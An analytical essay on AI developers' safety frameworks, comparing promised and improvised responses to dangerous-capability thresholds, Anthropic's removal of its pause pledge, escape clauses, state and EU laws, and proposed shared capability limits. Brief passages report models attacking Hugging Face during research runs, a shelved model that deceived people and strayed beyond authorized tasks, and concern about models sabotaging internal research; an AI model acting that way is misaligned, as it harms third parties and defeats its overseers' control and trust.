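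Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence against the assumption that investors always punish caution. One morning's trading does not show what a long delay would cost, and weekend rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption may also have contributed to the rise.

### Models held back without a matching threshold

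Anthropic had held back a model earlier in the year, although its policy had no threshold for the danger. In April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as its most capable frontier model to date, but did not release it to the public. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, attributed the decision to the model's ability to find unknown flaws in essentially all major software, including every major operating system and browser. A public release would have helped attackers before defenders could fix the flaws.

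Anthropic withheld general access to the model until June 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyberattack threshold, so releasing the model in April would not have broken any commitment in the policy. Discretion worked well in this case, since a company that only followed its listed thresholds could have released the model. In 2019, OpenAI also initially withheld GPT-2, a much weaker model, because it did not know what people might do with it.

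OpenAI similarly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. These tests measured how the model tends to behave, not the capabilities covered by OpenAI's thresholds.

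Readers who judge a framework only by its thresholds can easily overlook decisions like these. Such decisions also don't guarantee that a company will act the same way with its next model. If Anthropic had decided in April that a competitor was too close behind, it could have released Mythos without having to explain why it had set aside a published rule.

### The record sorted four ways

A dated record makes it easier to tell which responses companies had promised and which they improvised. The delay in the table starts at the company's announcement, where there was one, because outsiders rarely know when staff first saw the result.

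| Date | Result or event | Promised beforehand | Response | Delay | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out a weapons risk from Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 protections | Protections in place at release | None | Promised action taken |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a cyber alert | A response plan | More testing, faster work on safeguards | Not public | Promised action taken |
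| July 2025 | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Safeguards before release | Safeguards in place at release | None | Promised action taken |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached a weapons alert | A response plan | Extra safeguards at release | None | Promised action taken |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | Protections against misuse and, on one reading, misbehavior | Protections against misuse | None for misuse | Promised action taken in part, no action alleged on the rest |
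| April 2026 | Mythos Preview showed dangerous cyber skills | Nothing for this danger | General access withheld | About two months | Action improvised |
| July 2026 | OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face | No matching threshold | Research runs stopped, some training paused | Runs stopped immediately | Action improvised |
| August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical for Astra | A halt until it specified safeguards | Partial pause, new safeguards, limited access | Paused at once, released after 27 days | Promised action taken in part, terms changed |
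| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in alignment tests | No matching threshold | Release shelved | No release date | Action improvised |
| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic met its AI research threshold | Security research, monitoring and reports | Company still evaluating the implications | Mostly no deadline | Terms changed earlier, response unfinished |
| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic cited inadequate safeguards | No link to a threshold reported | Release and training delays | At least six weeks for training | Action improvised |

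Most of the cases in which a company did what it had promised are from 2025. The triggers were new, but the companies had months to prepare. They had promised classifiers, security and further testing, which they could have ready for the launch and which did not prevent them from selling their products. These cases are good evidence that companies can keep a promise they have prepared for, but much weaker evidence that they would keep one that required them to stop for a year.

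Companies improvised more often in 2026, and several of their actions were stricter than anything they had promised. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, and OpenAI shelved a model it could presumably have sold. These actions were not irresponsible just because they were unplanned, but they suggest that the thresholds missed some of the dangers the companies took most seriously, including attacks by their own models during tests.

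Astra is partly a case of changed terms because OpenAI worked out the Critical safeguards only after the trigger. On August 18 it also announced that it would revise its whole framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that day. A change of terms can be an improvement, and OpenAI did add monitoring during training, which the old framework had not covered well. But OpenAI wrote the new standard it had to meet, and did so while the model was on hold.

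Anthropic's latest definition of its research threshold took effect on July 8, 2026, a week before the date by which METR thinks the models may have crossed the threshold. Anthropic may not have revised the definition to avoid the threshold, and it did eventually declare the threshold met under the new definition. But if the possibility METR considered less likely had been correct, Anthropic would have announced the crossing 118 days after it happened.

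The "no action" category contains only an allegation, the Midas Project's complaint. The public record is least reliable for this category because a company that ignores a worrying result will rarely disclose it.

### Why no response rate follows

Nobody has a list of every time an AI model reached a threshold, so nobody can calculate how often companies responded. A hospital can calculate its response rate because its software scores every patient and records each alert, including those that staff ignore.

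The table contains seven declared threshold triggers or alerts, excluding the attack, the improvised decisions and later models that reached the same levels. It is undisputed that companies completed the promised action after four of the seven (57 percent). The count rises to six (86 percent) if we accept OpenAI's reading of its framework and count Astra as a success. Even if these seven were a random sample of similar events, six successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 42 percent to nearly 100 percent.

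The seven declared triggers are not a random sample. If companies had five other results that should have counted as triggers and declared none of them, the response rate would be six out of 12, or 50 percent, and the public record would look the same.

The rate also depends on how one chooses to count repeated triggers. Once a model reaches a threshold, its successors usually do too. In July, for example, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons, a level its models had been near or past for more than a year. If 20 later models each launched with protections that already existed, counting all of them would raise the rate from six of seven to 26 of 27, or 96 percent, even though the companies would be no more willing to accept a costly delay.

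The delays are also hard to interpret, because a company that is more open about its results can look slower. A company might find on March 1 that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability and needs 60 days to build safeguards. The public sees a 60-day delay if the company announces the result immediately, but no delay if it waits until April 30 and announces the result, the safeguards and the product together. OpenAI's 27-day delay with Astra is visible only because it announced an uncertain result before it was ready to release the model.

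A company could publish the date and result of every major evaluation, along with the threshold and the action it had promised to take at that threshold, and let an outside organization check the list against internal records. METR's work at Anthropic, described in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), comes closest so far. The reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster.

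That is a legitimate worry, though METR could at least disclose that redactions had occurred and describe the important ones. But full access would not settle every case. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it, so two honest auditors could read the same records and disagree about how many triggers there had been.

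## Deciding how firmly to bind the organization in advance

An organization that has chosen a response must also decide how hard it will be to back out. Suppose an AI model reaches a threshold a week before its launch, and the safeguards are not ready. A fixed rule requires the company to delay the launch until they are. A default with recorded overrides requires the same delay unless a named person decides otherwise and writes down why. A duty to publish, alone, lets the company launch on time if it discloses the result and explains its decision.

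| | Fixed rule | Default with recorded overrides | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must happen at the threshold | Delay | Delay, or a signed reason for going ahead | A public account of the result and the decision |
| Who can avoid the delay | Nobody, unless the company changes the rule | A named person, ideally with a second approver | Whoever runs the company |
| What outsiders can check | Whether the launch waited | Whether it waited, and how often people overrode the default | Whether the report came out |
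| Main weakness | It applies even when it is wrong | Overrides can become routine | The model itself need not change |

How firmly a default binds depends on how much effort it takes to override. Kentucky's judges could override theirs by giving a two-word reason over the phone, and they did so about half the time. A chief executive who needed the board's approval and had to make a public statement would probably override a default less often. Even a fixed rule can usually be rewritten by the company that wrote it.

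### Why a good plan looks worse once the result arrives

The best-known argument for binding comes from economics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. But once houses are there, protecting them is worth the expense, so the government builds dams. People expect this, so they build the houses. The government makes the best choice available at the time, yet the result is worse than if a law had banned building there.

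A promise to delay an AI model can fail in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $20 million if a company starts work on it early. If it is missing at launch, waiting for it will cost $300 million in lost sales, while releasing the model without it will cause $200 million of harm on average. Even a company that counts all of that harm will then release the model. The product team can predict this, so it has little reason to give up engineers for the safeguard, and the company ends up causing the harm. If the company could not release without the safeguard, the team would spend $20 million to avoid losing $300 million. The rule would save $180 million without the company having to delay the model.

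A real company bears only part of the harm it causes, so it has even more reason to release. It also loses sales immediately if it delays, whereas the harm from releasing may never happen.

The argument assumes that the team can build the safeguard. If the chance of building it in time is q, the rule costs on average

20 + 300 × (1 − q) million dollars,

compared with $200 million without the rule. The rule is therefore better only if q is above 40 percent. When nobody knows how to build the safeguard, the rule mostly just imposes the delay.

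The team has reason to build the $20 million safeguard even if it doubts that the company will enforce the rule, as long as it sees more than about a 7 percent chance of losing the $300 million. If the safeguard cost $200 million, the chance would have to be above 67 percent. A promise that people only half believe may therefore be enough to get cheap safeguards built, but not expensive ones.

Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. The company credits its old policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, and says the burden was reasonable. Karnofsky, who has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025, believes its models would have been easier to misuse without something like that policy. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without one. But the company and Karnofsky both made these claims while explaining why they wanted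 looser commitments, so they had little reason to exaggerate the benefits of strict ones.

### Why Anthropic removed its promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment" not to build or release a potentially catastrophic model without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which dropped that language. The company kept all its existing protections, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but weakened its promises about future models.

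Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

The argument is reasonable if Anthropic really is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. But every company can believe this about itself, and if they all act on the belief, none of them will pause. The argument also gets stronger as the race gets closer, which is when a promise to pause would matter most.

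The second reason was that the company might be unable to keep the promise. The old policy left its higher safety levels largely undefined, but Karnofsky says staff generally understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company's leaders thought models might need the necessary protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach it by then without pausing or slowing down nearly as much. In the invented example, q would be close to zero. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

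A disruptive response also gives a company a reason to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. If doing so would stop work for years, everyone who assesses the model is under pressure to find it slightly below the threshold. Williams and Freund list this among Anthropic's justifications for the change, and Karnofsky thought the old requirements were harming the company's risk assessments. This is a good argument against letting a company judge its own results under a harsh rule, but a weaker one against the rule itself, because the company could let an outside organization decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or require safeguards whenever testers cannot rule the danger out.

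### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0, two years after making the case for if-then commitments. He argues that a company should bind itself only when it is confident the promised action will still be right when the time comes. Whether a lone pause would help depends on the political climate and on what evidence the company can show, and he doubts anyone can write those conditions down in advance. He expected that a pause in early 2026 would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and hire. He prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable. He also says that a voluntary pause was never a main aim of these policies, and his 2024 paper did allow for escape clauses.

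Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objects to what the company had told people about it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Habryka as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When one critic objected that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the policy's conditions and had not promised that they would never change.

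Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement, gave some support to Habryka's account. He wrote that many colleagues had described the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgment and included himself in the criticism, but he did not remember Karnofsky ever describing them that way.

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had broken the old rule, but concludes that the company now has "no commitments, only statements of intent". Karnofsky treats public anger over broken commitments as a reason to make fewer of them, but Mowshowitz points out that this anger is most of what enforces a voluntary commitment, so a company that drops the commitment also escapes the penalty for breaking it.

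Mowshowitz's conclusion goes a little too far, since Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections and to delay in two situations. But it can revise those promises too. Karnofsky replies that revision is not easy, because version 3.0 took a year from when he began pushing for it in February 2025. Resistance did slow that change, although it came from inside the company. The policy now requires the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and lets Anthropic publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

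If a company withdraws a promise before it becomes expensive to keep, no one learns whether the company would have kept it. Withdrawing it also makes the next promise less believable, and the next safeguards may cost much more than classifiers did. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead in almost all circumstances, but has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if it ever pauses for a long time at significant cost. The pause on general releases that Eadicicco reported in November 2026 might eventually count as such a pause.

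Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, first viewed the change negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They think a pause would have been a credible warning that could have moved governments to act, whereas a report disclosing unacceptable risk would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reporting. But they had never thought a pause was likely, and they value the reports on models that Anthropic uses only internally. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow.

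They reach this conclusion by comparing three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. Anthropic could also have made the promise a default, so that a model without adequate safeguards would wait unless the board and the trust both approved its release and published their reasons. This would have let the company keep up with a reckless competitor while making its executives argue for each exception. Anthropic's policy already requires both bodies to approve a risk report when the decision to proceed relies heavily on what competitors are doing, but it has no general rule that the model waits if they refuse approval on safety grounds.

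Painter, quoted by Mowshowitz, raises a related concern that without a clear line that temporarily stops development, danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. A default would keep that line, even if the company sometimes decided to cross it.

### Escape clauses

Anthropic's old promise always had exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor without equivalent safeguards reached a threshold, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. The company would have to acknowledge the overall risk and put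 significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause with stricter conditions for lowering safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support its claim that they are.

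The last condition is meant to stop companies from weakening their safeguards in response to one another, since each would have to remain safer than the one it was responding to. But a company can easily be safer than one with almost no safeguards. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met every condition. A stronger clause would require an outside organization to confirm the facts about the competitor and would expire after a few months unless the company justified it again.

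Anthropic's earlier policy started with strong safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors were careless. Its current policy no longer needs an escape clause of this kind because it starts with a lower minimum and commits Anthropic to doing more if it has a clear lead or if its competitors are careful.

The reversal matters most when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing. Missing evidence left the strong safeguards in place under the old policy but leaves only the minimum under the new one, because the promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close or "strong evidence" that all the relevant ones are safe. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell. It also promises a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better for about the same cost, though it will not necessarily delay a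 model to do so.

### Thresholds that changed as models approached them

A company can also weaken a commitment by changing the threshold or the safeguard. Anthropic did this several times when a model was near the threshold, and published each change.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | What was close | Its stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2025 | Its ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders | Claude Opus 4 launched under that standard eight days later | Theft by insiders added little to the risks in question |
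| February 24, 2026 | One higher AI research threshold replaced two | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported difficulty ruling out the lower one | The general reasons for rewriting the policy |
| April 2, 2026 | "Doubling" now clearly meant the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Its models were speeding up research | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| July 8, 2026 | Steady or slowing progress no longer counted, however much AI contributed | METR thought its models might have crossed the line by July 15 | The threshold should mark runaway self-improvement |

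Before the May 2025 change, the security standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that people with little expertise would more likely get dangerous help by tricking a public model than by stealing one, and that few employees could steal the weights. For its research threshold, it was worried about models sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft. These reasons are sensible, although a single employee who leaked the weights could give many people an unprotected model. The change also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether the original standard would have delayed the launch.

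The February 2026 change, which removed the lower research threshold, was more significant. Under that threshold, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have had to develop a case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to an acceptable level. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

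Anthropic had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that same day. Thomas says that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025, so Anthropic did not devise the change for the sake of one model. The change still removed a requirement just as the company was losing confidence that its models fell below the threshold.

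The April wording ruled out the easier way to reach the new threshold, which was to double researchers' productivity. That does not necessarily double progress, which also depends on things like computing power. Anthropic said on its website that the April updates did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in the policy's changelog.

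Other revisions made thresholds easier to reach. By July, the research threshold also covered models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff, and the company could declare it met based on expected progress, as it did in November. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. It lowered the level of harm from "far beyond" COVID-19 to comparable with it, but required the model to substitute for a world-leading specialist instead of just giving significant help. Whether that threshold is stricter overall is unclear. The July version was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2, so by then the company had not redefined the research threshold after declaring it met.

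A company needs to be able to correct a bad threshold, and it often discovers the fault only when a model gets close to it. It could apply stricter rules immediately but apply looser ones only to models whose training starts after the change. Under this policy, Anthropic would have had to launch Opus 4 in May 2025 under the original security standard or request an override. The policy would be a small burden if the old rule was easy to meet. Otherwise, the public would learn that the company had loosened the rule because it could not comply.

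### What the laws require

Governments can make a commitment harder to withdraw. The main duties in California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

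Senate Bill 53 makes it illegal for a developer to break a commitment that is still in force in its framework, but it does not require any particular response to a dangerous result. The developer can also loosen the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law may also enforce a different promise from the one the public knows. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI also has a separate framework for legal purposes. A company with two documents can keep its ambitious promises out of the enforceable one. It is unclear whether a court would accept that division, and the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex assumed that the law applied to OpenAI's better-known framework.

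New York came closer to setting the response in advance. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published frameworks. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee developers.

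The European Union's code of practice has the firmest rule of the three. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines for violations. A company that signs may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. However, the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk.

| | Who sets the threshold? | Does the law fix the response? |
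|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | The company | No, the company must follow its own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The company | No, the company must follow its own framework |
| EU code of practice | The company, subject to the regulator's assessment | Partly, the company may not proceed if the risk is unacceptable |

These laws mostly turn voluntary publication into a legal duty. Anthropic counts this as a success of its policy, which it had hoped would influence legislation. But if legislators mainly require what companies already promise, as Karnofsky expects, a company that drops its promise to pause makes it less likely that a law will require companies to pause. Mowshowitz makes this objection too.

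### When a law fixed the response for banks

American banking law is an example of a legislature specifying both the threshold and the response. During the 1980s, regulators let many failing savings institutions stay open, which made the eventual losses larger. Like the government Kydland and Prescott described, they were tempted to wait, because closing an institution caused trouble immediately and waiting might not. In 1991, Congress created a system called prompt corrective action to limit regulators' discretion.

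The system depends on a bank's capital, roughly what it owns minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the public fund that insures them. As capital falls through a series of set levels, regulators must impose increasingly strict measures. An undercapitalized bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators must take control of it within 90 days. They can choose another action only if they document why it would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which runs the insurance fund, agrees.

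This does well on the five-part test. It specifies the result, the action, who must act and by when. It applies by default, with any overrides recorded, and the bank can't rewrite it. Regulators also had many chances to use it after the 2008 financial crisis.

In *Bank Regulation*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2011), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund. Every bank that went through the system because of low capital and then failed during the period still caused the fund a loss. Relative to the banks' size, those losses were similar to those from failed banks that had never gone through it.

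One cause was that capital is a lagging indicator. A bank's loans can go bad long before it records the losses, so it may look well capitalized when already in serious trouble. GAO found that earnings, the quality of a bank's loans and its access to cash could give earlier warning. Regulators could already act on these signs at their discretion, but they did so inconsistently. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers that would require earlier action.

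GAO's comparison shows that a firm response can come too late if it depends on the wrong measurement. It does not prove that the system was useless, because a comparison of failed banks leaves out any that recovered because regulators stepped in, and the crisis was unusually severe.

AI companies could have the same problem. If Anthropic's models had already crossed its AI research threshold by July, as METR thought plausible, a law requiring a halt at that threshold would not have triggered the halt until November, when the company declared the threshold met. An early warning level would help, as would a second trigger based on something that changes sooner, such as how much of a company's research its models do without supervision. Like a bank that values its own loans, an AI company produces much of the evidence about itself, so regulators would need access to its internal records.

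### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

If competition is the main reason companies will not bind themselves, they could try to make a joint commitment. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

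A shared limit would answer Anthropic's main objection to pausing, since a company that stopped at the limit would not fall behind others that also stopped. It would not bind companies that refused to join. It would also be only as firm as the standard for adequate safeguards, and if each company judged its own safeguards, the limit would have the same weakness as the frameworks.

The companies would also need a measurement they could all use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and gives a precise number, which would avoid some of the ambiguity of tests for dangerous abilities.

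Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.
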